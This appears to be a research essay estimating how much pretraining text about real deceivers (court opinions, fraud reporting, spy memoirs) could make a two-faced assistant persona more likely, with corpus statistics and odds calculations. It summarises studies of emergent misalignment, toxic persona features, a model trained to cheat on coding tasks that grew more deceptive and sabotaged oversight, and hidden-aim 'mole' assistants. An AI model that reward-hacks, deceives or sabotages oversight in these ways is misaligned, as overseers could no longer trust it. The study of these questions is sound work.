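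The civil fraud category is both too broad and too narrow. It includes truth-in-lending suits, which concern lenders who failed to disclose the terms of a loan properly, possibly by oversight. It omits suits in which investors accuse a company of lying but sue under securities law, and contract suits that include a claim of fraud. Adding every securities, commodities and racketeering suit raises the total to only 1.7 per cent of civil filings, and that still omits deceit in contract cases.

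The figures for people sentenced are similar to those for people charged. Fraud, theft and embezzlement together accounted for 7.6 per cent of the 66,662 people in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Individuals by Type of Crime*. Another 559 people, or 0.8 per cent, had committed offences against the administration of justice, according to its *Guilty Pleas and Trials in Each Circuit and District*.

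Ten perjury defendants in a year may undercount the people who lied under oath, because prosecutors can bring other charges and judges can respond to a lie at sentencing. Under the guideline in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Obstructing or Impeding the Administration of Justice* (2005), a judge who finds that a defendant wilfully obstructed the case raises the seriousness of the offence by two levels. Judges did so for 1,355 people, or 2.2 per cent of those with complete records, according to the Commission's *Sentenced Individuals Receiving Chapter Three Guideline Adjustments*. Not all of these people had lied, since obstruction also includes threatening a witness.

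Judges also raised the sentencing level of 1,077 people, or 1.8 per cent, for abusing a position of trust or using a special skill. This is probably the closest official count of two-faced characters, since a bookkeeper who steals for years has to keep the employer's trust. The count is imperfect because some of these people misused only a professional skill.

The mix of cases can change quickly for reasons unrelated to honesty. Civil filings fell by 26 per cent in 2024, partly because fewer people sued over defective earplugs, the Congressional Research Service (2025) reports. Petitions from detained non-citizens were the largest civil category in March 2026, with 9,059 that month, according to TRAC's *Civil Filings for March 2026*. The federal courts had received 2,305 such petitions in the whole year to September 2025. These figures are also weak evidence about state courts, which supply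 many of the opinions in the Harvard collection, or about earlier centuries.

### Being wrong without lying

Suppose a roofer testifies that they finished a job on 3 March, and the customer says it was 10 March. The testimony is a lie if the roofer knows the customer is right, but a mistake if the roofer misread an old diary. The two might instead agree on the dates and honestly disagree about whether a roof that drips in a violent storm is sound. Or they might agree about everything that happened and ask a judge whether "completion" in their contract includes the gutters, which is a question of law.

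One side loses in each of these disputes, and a judge may write that the court rejects that side's argument. People can lose an argument without lying, so a court record gives a model an example of a liar only when someone in the case lied.

Questions of law are especially common on appeal. Appeal judges do not normally rehear witnesses. They generally accept the trial court's findings of fact unless they are seriously flawed, and concentrate on whether the court applied the law correctly. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* explains that each federal court of appeals can decide a point of law independently unless the Supreme Court has settled it. Judges in Chicago and Atlanta may therefore interpret the same statute in opposite ways, although everyone involved is sincere.

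A dispute over benefits can go on for a long time without any accusation of lying. In an invented example, Ruth, a warehouse worker, injures her back and applies for disability benefits.

1. Ruth's doctor writes that she can sit for two hours a day. A doctor working for the benefits agency reads the same scans and estimates six.
2. An agency judge prefers the second opinion, decides that Ruth could do a desk job and turns her down.
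3. Ruth sues. A federal judge reads the file, finds enough evidence for the agency's decision and upholds it.
4. Ruth appeals. Her lawyer points out that the agency judge never mentioned a nerve test that supported her doctor.
5. The appeal court agrees that the agency judge should have considered the test, and sends the case back for a new decision.

At least one of the doctors is wrong about how long Ruth can sit, and the agency judge overlooked some evidence, but all of them believe what they say. The appeal court might still write that the agency judge "discounted" Ruth's account of her pain or found it "inconsistent" with the scans. A researcher who searched for such words to count accusations of lying would wrongly include her case.

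Opposing witnesses rarely testify in court in real benefits cases. Of the 13,792 Social Security cases that federal trial courts closed in the year to September 2025, five reached trial.

### When somebody has to be disbelieved

At a trial, two people may swear to accounts that cannot both be true, and a judge or jury has to choose between them. Many such conflicts come from honest mistakes, since people misjudge distances and forget dates. An honest mistake is less plausible when one business partner swears that the other agreed to destroy financial records, and the other swears that the conversation never took place.

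Trials, which generate far more text than pleas, also include more than their share of fraud. Fraud defendants were 7.5 per cent of the federal defendants whose cases ended in the year to September 2025, but 15 per cent of those who stood trial (233 of 1,555). Criminal cases made up 9,392 of the 41,824 appeals filed that year, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Table B-1*. If fraud also made up 15 per cent of criminal appeals, fraud prosecutions would account for about 3 per cent of all federal appeals. The true figure could be lower, because people who pleaded guilty also appeal, often over their sentences.

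An opinion in a fraud appeal can reveal a lot about deceit. After a conviction, appeal judges normally describe the evidence in the way that best supports the verdict. Jurors may have spent three weeks hearing arguments about whether a fund manager knew that the money was gone, but the judge writes as fact that the manager told investors their savings were safe and spent them on a house. A few pages can then describe the false front, the real aim and how it was hidden, much as a history of Kim Philby does.

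Complaints include accusations of deceit that nobody has proved. Journalists generally need evidence before they call a named person a fraud, but a plaintiff can make the accusation in a complaint before a court has tested it. If the case settles, the accusation stays in the record without a finding on whether it was true. Exposure selection is therefore weaker for complaints than for books about spies. The effect of complaints on a model is also harder to predict, since some of the people accused are innocent.

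Most convicted defendants do eventually admit what they did. Judges gave 96 per cent of sentenced people credit for accepting responsibility. Because that credit shortens sentences, accepting responsibility is poor evidence of remorse. But these admissions mean that many criminal records end with the offender and the prosecutor agreeing about the facts, which is unusual in a story about deceit.

Caseload categories cannot show how often judges discuss whether someone lied. An opinion in a drug case may depend on whether a police officer invented the reason for a search, while one in a fraud case may be about a missed deadline. To measure this, researchers would have to read a random sample of opinions and record whether anyone accused a person of deliberate deceit, whether the court agreed, and how long the deceit had lasted.

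Even allowing for that uncertainty, only some court records belong among the deception-heavy genres. These include fraud prosecutions, suits by cheated investors, trials that depend on one person's word against another's, and probably the filings that journalists buy. But most federal cases fall into other categories, and many of those depend on what a statute requires or whether a prisoner met a deadline. Counting all 10 million opinions on CourtListener as writing about liars would greatly exaggerate the objection to the sincerity advantage.

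Some of these opinions may even support the sincerity advantage. Crime reporters and historians of espionage rarely write at length about people who were honest throughout, but a judge deciding a case like Ruth's has to describe what several honest people wanted, said and did over years. The account ends without anyone being exposed as a liar.

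## Whose voice a model learns from a story about a liar

Reporters, historians and judges write most of the text about liars, and they generally mean what they say. A language model can learn to speak sincerely from a book's author even when the book is about a swindler, but to predict the text well, it also has to work out what the swindler will say next.

### One news report, several voices

This invented passage could come from a local newspaper:

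> Martin Hale kept the books at Westbrook Hospice for eleven years. "Every penny goes to the patients," he told donors at the 2019 dinner. Bank records show that by then he had moved £340,000 into an account in his late mother's name. He visited the wards on Fridays so nobody would wonder why he stayed late. When an auditor asked about the account, he said it held a bequest.

| Part of the passage | Whose voice | What helps to predict it |
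|---|---|---|
| "kept the books at Westbrook Hospice", "bank records show" | The reporter, speaking sincerely | How reporters state facts and point to evidence |
| "had moved £340,000", "so that nobody would wonder" | The reporter, describing the liar | What Hale wanted and how he hid it |
| "Every penny goes to the patients" | Hale | What an honest treasurer would tell donors |
| "he said it held a bequest" | The reporter's words, but Hale's claim | What explanation might satisfy an auditor |

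An honest treasurer could have spoken the quoted line, and only the rest of the report shows that it is a lie. The description reveals the hidden aim and the method of concealment, which, according to the case for sincerity, are the parts of a two-faced character that are hard to specify. Hale would never have written the sentence about Fridays while he was still stealing.

Some sentences are harder to attribute to either the writer or the liar. A more literary author might simply write "The account held a bequest" and leave readers to realise that this is only what Hale wanted the auditor to think.

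### What the narrator may teach

Fraud reporting arguably strengthens the sincerity advantage, because the voice in a fraud report is the reporter's. A good reporter checks claims, names the evidence, corrects mistakes in print and treats deceit as wrong. Historians and judges do much the same. Someone who reviews a kettle is sincere too, but the review seldom shows them checking whether someone else's claim is true.

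Some evidence suggests that models group such speakers together. Joshi and colleagues, who tested the idea on a small scale in their arithmetic experiment, propose that truthful sources share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and that a model combines these sources into a general "truthful persona". They also tested Alpaca, an early assistant, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Extra training on true answers to some of the questions raised its share of truthful answers to 164 others from 39 to 74 per cent, although the facts involved were unrelated. Training on false answers cut the share to 10 per cent. Training on ordinary quiz questions brought no improvement, so practice at answering does not explain the result. But many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and the model may have improved partly by learning to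 say "no".

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked which characters an assistant most resembles. They had three open models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged each model's internal activity for every role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and tricksters, to professional ones, such as evaluators, reviewers, analysts and consultants. The model's ordinary assistant character was close to the professional end.

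Post-training does not seem to have created this direction. Lu and colleagues took it from two finished assistants and added it to the activity of the same models before post-training. With the direction added, those models completed "My job is to" with descriptions of therapists and consultants more often and religious callings less often. They also completed "I would describe myself as" more often with traits such as friendly and kind.

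This supports the argument from narrators, since an investigative reporter resembles a reviewer or an analyst in many ways. But a professional manner does not guarantee loyalty. Ana Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading Cuba analyst while secretly working for Cuba, and her reports had to read like a loyal analyst's. An assistant's resemblance to analysts in general is therefore weak evidence that it differs from a disloyal one.

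Lu and colleagues included a spy and a saboteur among their roles. In one of the models, Qwen 3 32B, these two stood out on a lesser direction, which the researchers tentatively describe as running from empathetic to blunt. The assistant was not close to either end. A model told to play a spy may also openly speak as one when asked for its opinions, which a working spy would not do, so the study probably did not capture how a spy behaves under cover.

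The comparison with a reporter also depends on the assistant's job. An assistant that explains a fraud to a user is in much the same position as the reporter. One that manages a hospice's accounts is in Hale's position, and the text about treasurers in its corpus may matter more than the writers' manner.

### What predicting the liar requires

Even when the narrator is sincere, the model still has to understand the liar. To continue the hospice story, as with the story of David's lukewarm reference for Linda, it has to represent what the characters know and want, including which explanation would satisfy the auditor. The objection is that a model that has learned to do this well has also learned a detailed two-faced character, which it could later use when speaking as itself.

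Several experiments show that models can reuse character traits in this way. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose work Marks and colleagues summarise, found persona vectors for traits including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Instructions, examples in the prompt and further training can move a model along such a vector. The vector for evil broke down into narrower features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which were active on pretraining text that illustrated those ideas. Marks and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Templeton and colleagues on a feature for secrecy. The feature was active on text in which people were secretive, and strengthening it made the assistant secretive.

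Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after training on bad advice or insecure code, and found a link between this malice and quoted speech in particular. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to one recognisable kind of text. From 2.1 million features they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most in the malicious versions, then tested the effect of strengthening or weakening them.

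The feature with the strongest effect was one that Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the malicious versions behave better. The web text that activated it most was mainly quotations from morally questionable characters. Among the ten strongest features, another responded to sarcasm in reported speech, and a third to sarcastic accounts of what not to do. In the original text, the writer was quoting someone else or joking, but strengthening these features affected what GPT-4o said as the assistant.

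However, the toxic persona has little in common with Hale or Montes. Its answers resemble those of a comically evil character, and it made GPT-4o recommend crimes more often without making it less accurate. A two-faced assistant would avoid open malice. The persona may be connected with deceit, because the feature was also more active in a model that Wang and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model showed no malice on their main test, although such training did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. The study is good evidence that models keep bad characters from their training text in a reusable form, but it does not show that any of these characters is a patient deceiver.

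*Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that small changes can have such broad effects because persona vectors act as gateways to large repertoires of behaviour that the model has already learned. It cites experiments in which adding a vector worked in a narrow band of middle layers and had almost no effect in late ones, as one would expect if the vector has to act before the model selects a repertoire. If this is right, training would not need to teach an assistant each of a mole's habits separately. Shifting the model along the right vector could bring out all of them, provided that pretraining had stored them together.

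### From a character on a page to an assistant

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, took 23 features that caused misbehaviour in four open models and searched a million web documents for the text that activated them most strongly. They found descriptions of villains on fan pages, stories about domination, first-person accounts of abuse, and opinion posts full of mockery. The accounts of abuse may well come from people who suffered it, so some of these features may respond to the conduct in a text regardless of who is speaking. None of the patterns described in the paper is fraud reporting or espionage history. The public corpus they searched may also differ from the models' training data, and a strong match does not prove that similar documents created a feature.

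They then trained the models on the documents they had found. Human-written text, tidied and paired with a suitable question, produced hardly any coherent misbehaviour. At higher learning rates the models often produced nonsense instead. New questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same documents had a clearer effect. After training on them, Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned replies to 10.4 per cent of test questions, compared with 4.0 per cent after training on questions and answers based on random documents.

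Vetter and colleagues suggest that the training attached an existing character to the assistant's role. If so, books on swindlers may teach a model what a swindler is like without making its assistant behave like one, which is fairly reassuring. But later training could still attach that character to the assistant. The researchers could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing caused the difference. Brief training of a finished assistant is also only a rough guide to what pretraining does.

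A description alone can change an assistant's conduct if it describes that assistant. Marks and colleagues recount an experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on many statements that Pangolin, an AI assistant, answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data included no examples of Pangolin doing so. A report about an AI system that deceived its developer might similarly lead a model to associate deception with an AI assistant, but a report about Hale provides no comparable basis for associating his habits with one.

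### Warnings that fail to warn

Whether the narrator's disapproval helps depends partly on whether a model keeps track of who says what. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found separate representations for the present speaker's emotions and the other speaker's. But the representations for the present speaker overlapped with ones derived from third-person stories. The model therefore seems to use some of the same representations for a character it describes and for one whose lines it is writing.

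When a reporter writes that Hale lied, the word "lied" is a label on his statement. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested whether labeling text as bad stops a model from copying it. Enkhbayar trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on several kinds of text about insecure code, mixed with clean code, then asked it for programs that could be written securely or insecurely.

| Training text | Insecure programs |
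|---|---|
| No extra training | 16.7% |
| Insecure code without a warning | 83.3% |
| Insecure code marked "do not use" | 76.7% |
| Prose about the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing mentions in fiction or news | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The warning made no statistically significant difference, whereas leaving out the code made a large one. If the result carries over to fraud reporting, a reporter who describes Hale's lies teaches a model less of them than one who quotes them at length, however strongly both disapprove. It may well not carry over, because the test involved only code and one small model. Every program from the model trained on warnings also reproduced the warning, so the model had learned to write a warning followed by bad code rather than simply ignoring the warning.

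Enkhbayar also found that one internal feature was about equally active whether a model wrote insecure code with a warning or without one, and concluded that models don't distinguish describing a flaw from committing it. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the model was writing insecure code both times.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested labels on factual claims with a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 40,000 machine-written documents that supported a false claim, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. They then checked whether its answers relied on the claim. In one version, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened acceptance of glaring falsehoods, such as a new law of gravity, but had little or no effect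 on acceptance of plausible claims. Whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none at all also made no difference. Yet models easily spotted the notice when the researchers asked them directly whether the documents were trustworthy.

One method did prevent the model from absorbing the claims. Slocum and colleagues trained it on conversations whose instructions called the claim false but told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer accepted the claim. They think the training had adjusted a role-playing part of the model and left its usual truthful character unchanged. Quotations in a news report might work similarly, so that training on Hale's lines would change how the model writes Hale and little else. But the protection was only partial when the researchers put a similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents,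 which are closer to what a model reads in pretraining.

A fraud report also differs from these documents in that most of it is true. In the experiment, a short notice contradicted a document that was otherwise consistently false, and Slocum and colleagues found that consistency was one of the things that mattered most. The hospice story reports the theft consistently, with the lie as an exception, so a model should correctly learn that Hale stole the money. It can still learn how he talked his way past an auditor, because the report is accurate about that too.

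### Learning which sources to trust

The best evidence that models can learn to weigh sources comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model on statements of who each alias stood for, along with questions and answers about those people. Each statement began with one of two random strings of letters. Statements with one string always agreed with the answers, and statements with the other never did. They then trained the model on new statements without questions. It later relied more on those with the reliable string, without having been told what the strings meant.

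The difference was small, but it grew with model size and first became noticeable at a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A model might likewise learn from its corpus that court findings agree with other documents more often than a defendant's denials do. Oddly, though, on a test that asked directly for the name behind an alias, statements with a new string did better than those with the reliable one. Slocum and colleagues also found no strong preference for credible sources. A famous institution's name on a web page is a weaker guide to reliability than the strings in the earlier experiment, which were perfect guides.

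Tests suggest that models also struggle to discount a source when the warning is in the prompt. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models answered multiple-choice questions after seeing a predictor's choice and its stated reliability. Both moved towards the predictor's answer even when the stated reliability was 0 per cent, which should have counted against that answer. They also moved further at 1 per cent than at 5 per cent. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) report a related weakness. When they added a "not" to a question, recent models kept their original answer in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, for example by naming Madrid when asked which city is not the capital of Spain.

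Developers can make sources easier to tell apart during training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web address before its text for most of pretraining, then leaving the addresses out at the end. Models learned up to a third faster, and adding a suitable address to a later prompt reduced harmful output. A model can use an address to tell a newspaper from a fan page, but not to tell the reporter from Hale within the same article.

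### When the liar tells the story

A con artist's memoir has no reliable narrator. The writer sounds candid in admitting to years of lying, but may still be lying about how clever the tricks were. Outward signs of quality do little to reveal this. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for whether models ignore dubious sources, counts sources with editorial review as trustworthy and fictional or unattributed ones as untrustworthy. A memoir has a named author and probably an editor, and its publisher may sell it as a true story. A model could learn from it that a writer can sound frank and friendly while deceiving the reader.

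A wiretap transcript has no narrator. Suppose the police record Hale telling his sister that the auditor suspects nothing, and ten minutes later record him telling the auditor about the bequest. Together the calls reveal both the front and the hidden aim in Hale's own words. If a judge later quotes them in an opinion, the judge becomes a narrator who explains that Hale was lying. A transcript is also a dialogue, like an assistant's conversation with a user. If the question-and-answer format produced the results in the experiments by Vetter and colleagues, transcripts may influence an assistant more than books do. Researchers could test this with real transcripts, which have the dialogue format without machine-written phrasing.

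A spy's autobiography is the most difficult case, because the narrator may be sincere about having deceived people. Kim Philby published *My Silent War* in 1968, five years after he fled to Moscow. Such a book can describe the secret loyalty and false friendliness truthfully, and present both as service to a good cause. The honest writer and the dishonest subject are then the same person, and he does not disapprove of what he did. Philby was also writing as a guest of the state he had spied for, which limited his candour. A developer who filtered training text by topic would treat his book and a historian's biography of him alike, although the biography may condemn the deception and the autobiography defends it.

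## How much of the training text this is and what it does to the odds

A spy's autobiography is one book in a corpus of trillions of words, and its influence depends partly on how much similar writing the corpus contains. Nobody appears to have counted how much training text is about deceivers, but researchers have sorted a large sample of the web by subject and type of page, and developers of open models publish lists of their sources. These give a rough range, which is enough to estimate how far factual writing about liars could reduce the odds in favour of a sincere assistant.

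### What is on the web pages

Developers take most of their training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of it by topic and format. The researchers defined 24 topics and 24 formats, used Llama language models to label a million pages, and trained small classifiers on those labels to categorize the whole sample.

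Developers often keep only the pages that score well on a quality filter. Wettig and colleagues measured how two such filters change the mix of text. FineWeb-Edu rates how educational a page is, and DCLM-fasttext rates how closely a page's wording resembles a reference set that consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4. For each filter, they kept the top-scoring pages, about 30 billion tokens.

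| Category | Whole sample | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Topics** | | | |
| Crime and Law | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Finance and Business | 7.5% | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| History | 2.3% | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| **Formats** | | | |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Non-fiction writing | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
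| Audio transcripts | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Every page has one topic and one format, so a newspaper report of a burglary counts under both the topic "Crime and Law" and the format "news articles". Adding those two shares would count it twice.

Crime and Law is only the 14th largest topic, but some writing about crime falls under other topics. Financial crime and litigation belong under Finance and Business, along with taxes, insurance and marketing, so an embezzler's story is probably there. Espionage has no topic of its own, so a history of Soviet moles could fall under History or Politics. Crime and Law presumably also includes a lot of text that isn't about liars, such as advice on contesting a speeding fine.

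The formats are more informative about character. "News articles" covers only journalists' reports of current events, while "non-fiction writing" includes long reads, profiles, memoirs and obituaries. Audio transcripts include those of podcasts and court hearings. Personal blogs, in which people mostly describe their own experiences and opinions, are by far the largest format, which supports the case for sincerity.

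FineWeb-Edu reduces the share of text about crime by about 30 per cent, while DCLM-fasttext slightly increases it. Both filters cut news articles and raise the share of longer non-fiction, FineWeb-Edu by a factor of 2.1 and DCLM-fasttext by a factor of 1.7. The filtered text may therefore describe fewer criminals, but each in more detail. FineWeb-Edu also removes most user reviews, which are a standard example of sincere everyday writing.

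These shares are approximate. The small classifiers were compared with the largest Llama model, not with human readers. Where that model was confident of its label, they agreed with it on 93.5 per cent of topics and 91.8 per cent of formats.

### Courts, news and books in named corpora

Older corpora list their legal text separately. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes an early open corpus of the same name, built from 22 sources. The following shares are by size and account for a model reading some sources more than once.

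| Source in the Pile | Share |
|---|---|
| Books3, a collection of fiction and non-fiction books | 12.07% |
| OpenWebText2, pages that Reddit users linked to and voted up | 10.01% |
| FreeLaw, American court opinions | 6.12% |
| Enron emails | 0.14% |

The Pile has no separate news source, although Reddit users link to a lot of news. According to the *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022), FreeLaw contains 3,562,015 court opinions and leaves out dockets, the lists of filings in each case, because they are mostly administrative. The average opinion is more than three times as long as the average page in the Pile's sample of Common Crawl.

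How much of this legal text concerns deceit is uncertain. Fraud prosecutions make up roughly 3 per cent of federal appeals. If fraud has the same share of the Pile's court opinions, those opinions make up only 0.2 per cent of the corpus. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) uses 3,412 South Korean criminal judgments, in which fraud and embezzlement account for 34 per cent of the charges. Applied to the Pile, that share would give 2.1 per cent. But the Korean judgments are a test set that balances convictions against acquittals, with 62 per cent acquittals, and they include no civil cases, so they do not show what courts normally deal with.

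Legal text also covers more than disputes. *Pile of Law* (2022), a 256-gigabyte legal dataset, includes congressional hearings, credit card agreements, and more than 40 gigabytes of contracts, which rarely tell stories about liars.

Some newer corpora still include court records on purpose. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected 7.6 terabytes of text that is openly licensed or out of copyright, including 6.7 million American court cases and some openly licensed news sites. If those cases are about as long as the opinions in the Pile, they make up roughly 1.4 per cent of the collection before any filtering or reweighting. Because of copyright, many of the books date from before 1929, and those cannot include a biography of Kim Philby, who was still a teenager that year.

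Other recent corpora have no separate legal or news source. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the seven parts of the pretraining mix for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI: web pages, two collections of scientific papers, two of mathematics, one of code, and Wikipedia with Wikibooks. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the mix for that model's successor as 76.1 per cent web pages, 13.6 per cent academic documents and 6.9 per cent code, with mathematics making up most of the rest. Court opinions and crime reports can still get in, but mainly as web pages. The developers also increased the share of science, mathematics and software among those web pages, which leaves a smaller share for other topics. Even so, *Olmix* (2026), which describes the method behind the Olmo 3 mix, places Crime and Law among the 12 largest of the 24 topics in DCLM, a widely used filtered web corpus.

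The way Olmo 3's web pages were prepared also affects how often the same story appears in training. Removing exact copies reduced the collection from 38.7 billion pages to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies brought it below 10 billion. This should eliminate most reprints of a news agency's report on an arrest but keep ten accounts of the arrest in different words, so many retellings of famous cases remain. The developers then repeated the highest-quality pages up to seven times. A polished long article about a fraudster could therefore appear several times in training, and an ordinary forum post about a boiler not at all.

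Commercial developers rarely disclose what is in their training data, and *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) points out that this is true even of companies that release their models. A developer that bought large collections of books or newspapers could have a considerably higher share of true crime and espionage history in its training data than these open corpora do.

### A range for deception-heavy non-fiction

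The web sample is the best starting point because it covers every subject. A low estimate includes only pages that tell a story about real people, taken here to be news articles, non-fiction writing and audio transcripts, which together make up 18.1 per cent of the sample. The estimate assumes that this share is the same in every topic. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are close to independent overall, but crime may well be an exception, since so much writing about it is news.

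A high estimate includes all of Crime and Law, not just the stories. The other percentages in the table are guesses about how much of each topic concerns deceit.

| Topic | Low assumption | Result | High assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and Law | Half of the stories | 0.28% | Everything | 3.10% |
| Finance and Business | 5% of the stories | 0.07% | 10% of everything | 0.75% |
| Politics and History | 1% of the stories | 0.02% | 1% of everything | 0.10% |
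| **Total** | | **0.4%** | | **4.0%** |

The same guesses give 0.3 to 2.7 per cent after filtering with FineWeb-Edu and 0.4 to 4.0 per cent after filtering with DCLM-fasttext, so the estimate depends more on the guesses than on the filtering.

The true share is probably nearer the bottom of the range. The high estimate includes pages that aren't about liars, such as those on parking law, and much writing about real crime concerns violence that involved no earlier deceit. The low estimate is too low if crime stories are unusually common within Crime and Law. But even if every page in that topic told a story and a third of those stories were about deceit, that third would make up only about 1 per cent of the sample.

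Researchers could narrow the range with little effort. WebOrganizer's *Corpus-200B*, the public version of the sample, includes statistics on how often each topic and format occur together, so anyone can look up how much of Crime and Law is news. *Essential-Web v1.0* labels 23.6 billion pages by type and by a subject code similar to a library's, fine enough to separate algebra from the rest of mathematics. Neither dataset has a label for deceit, so a person or a model would still have to read a few thousand of the crime, business and history pages and record who deceived whom and for how long.

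### Working out the odds

The following calculation is only an illustration. In the 91-day diary study, lies made up 7 per cent of everyday communication, and about a tenth of those were more than white lies. If we treat the resulting 0.7 per cent as the share of characters who are seriously deceitful, the odds are 99.3 to 0.7, or about 142 to 1, in favour of sincerity.

Adding deception-heavy non-fiction turns the share of deceitful characters into a weighted average:

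deceitful share = (1 − *s*) × *b* + *s* × *d*

Here *s* is the share of text that is deception-heavy non-fiction, *d* is the share of deceitful characters within it, and *b* is the share everywhere else. Take the top of the range, 4 per cent, and assume that half the characters in such writing are liars:

0.96 × 0.7% + 0.04 × 50% = 2.67%

The odds fall to about 36 to 1. This is a loss of about 2 bits, where each bit lost halves the odds.

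Half is a high proportion of liars, since most of the people in *In Cold Blood* are honest. It also gives the liar as much weight as everyone else combined, although the narrator writes nearly all the words. In the invented report about the hospice treasurer Martin Hale, only 6 of the 69 words quote him directly. If a model learns mainly from whoever is speaking, and liars supply 5 per cent of the words in these genres, the deceitful share is only 0.87 per cent and the odds are about 114 to 1, a loss of 0.3 bits.

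Which of these two ways of counting is better depends on whether a model learns a character from the character's own words or from descriptions of the character. Experiments suggest that it learns something from both, so the realistic figure may lie between the two counts.

### Changing the inputs

The next table keeps the everyday rate at 0.7 per cent and varies the other two inputs. The last row goes well beyond the range for web text, to cover a developer with a large collection of crime books and newspapers.

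| Deception-heavy share of text | Odds if liars are 5% | Bits lost | Odds if liars are 50% | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 138 to 1 | 0.04 | 110 to 1 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 134 to 1 | 0.1 | 83 to 1 | 0.8 |
| 4% | 114 to 1 | 0.3 | 36 to 1 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 87 to 1 | 0.7 | 17 to 1 | 3.1 |

None of these combinations comes close to making a deceitful character as likely as a sincere one. If liars are never more than half the characters in any genre, simple averaging over any mix of genres cannot make a deceitful character more likely than a sincere one.

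Non-fiction about liars lowers the odds that a character is honest by more when ordinary characters are more honest. Suppose that only 0.1 per cent of ordinary characters are seriously deceitful, so the odds start at 999 to 1. If 4 per cent of the text is deception-heavy and half its characters are liars, the odds drop to 47 to 1, a loss of 4.4 bits. If 5 per cent of ordinary characters are deceitful, perhaps because the web has so much advertising, the odds start at 19 to 1 and drop only to 14 to 1, a loss of half a bit. The more honest everyday writing is, the larger the share of liars who come from non-fiction. In this example, non-fiction liars make up 2 per cent of all characters, so the odds could not exceed 49 to 1 even if all ordinary characters were honest.

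A loss of 2 bits is small compared with what post-training could do. If a two-faced assistant were 0.1 per cent more likely to give each training answer, about 1,360 independent answers would reduce the odds by the same amount. The loss is also small compared with the 10 bits a character loses if its description needs ten extra binary digits. True stories about double agents may therefore matter more through their effect on how easy such a character is to specify, which this calculation leaves out.

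### Lies, liars and two-faced characters

The everyday figure of 0.7 per cent is the share of messages that contain a serious lie, but the formula requires the share of characters who are deceitful. The figure would be 0.7 per cent if everyone told one serious lie in every 143 messages, and a model would then have no distinct group of deceitful people to learn from. It would also be 0.7 per cent if that share of people lied seriously in everything they said and nobody else did. Surveys find that some people lie much more than others, so the real pattern is somewhere between these two, but the surveys don't measure how many people a reader would describe as deceitful.

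An even larger gap separates a liar from a two-faced character. Suppose that one in a hundred serious liars in everyday text is two-faced, compared with one in ten of the liars in deception-heavy non-fiction, where moles and long-term embezzlers are more common. Both fractions are invented. With 4 per cent of such text and half its characters liars, the calculation becomes:

| | Serious liars | Two-faced characters |
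|---|---|---|
| Share in everyday text | 0.7% | 0.007% |
| Share in deception-heavy text | 50% | 5% |
| Odds for sincerity without that text | 142 to 1 | About 14,300 to 1 |
| Odds for sincerity with it | 36 to 1 | About 480 to 1 |
| Bits lost | 2.0 | 4.9 |

Under the stricter definition, the odds favour the sincere character much more strongly, because two-faced people are rare even in books about crime. But non-fiction also lowers those odds by much more, because readers rarely meet a recognisable mole anywhere else. A defender of the sincerity advantage could fairly cite the final odds, and a critic could fairly cite the size of the drop.

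The calculation also leaves out fiction, because it treats everything outside deception-heavy non-fiction as everyday communication. Creative writing is 1.9 per cent of the web sample and 5.4 per cent after filtering with DCLM-fasttext, and novelists often write about traitors too. Including fiction would lower the starting odds, so non-fiction would account for a smaller share of the loss.

### The average page and the page that resembles the task

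The most serious problem with all these calculations is that they average over the whole corpus. Text about spies has little effect on how a model predicts the next line of a recipe. Its predictions of what an assistant will say should likewise depend most on text that resembles the assistant's situation.

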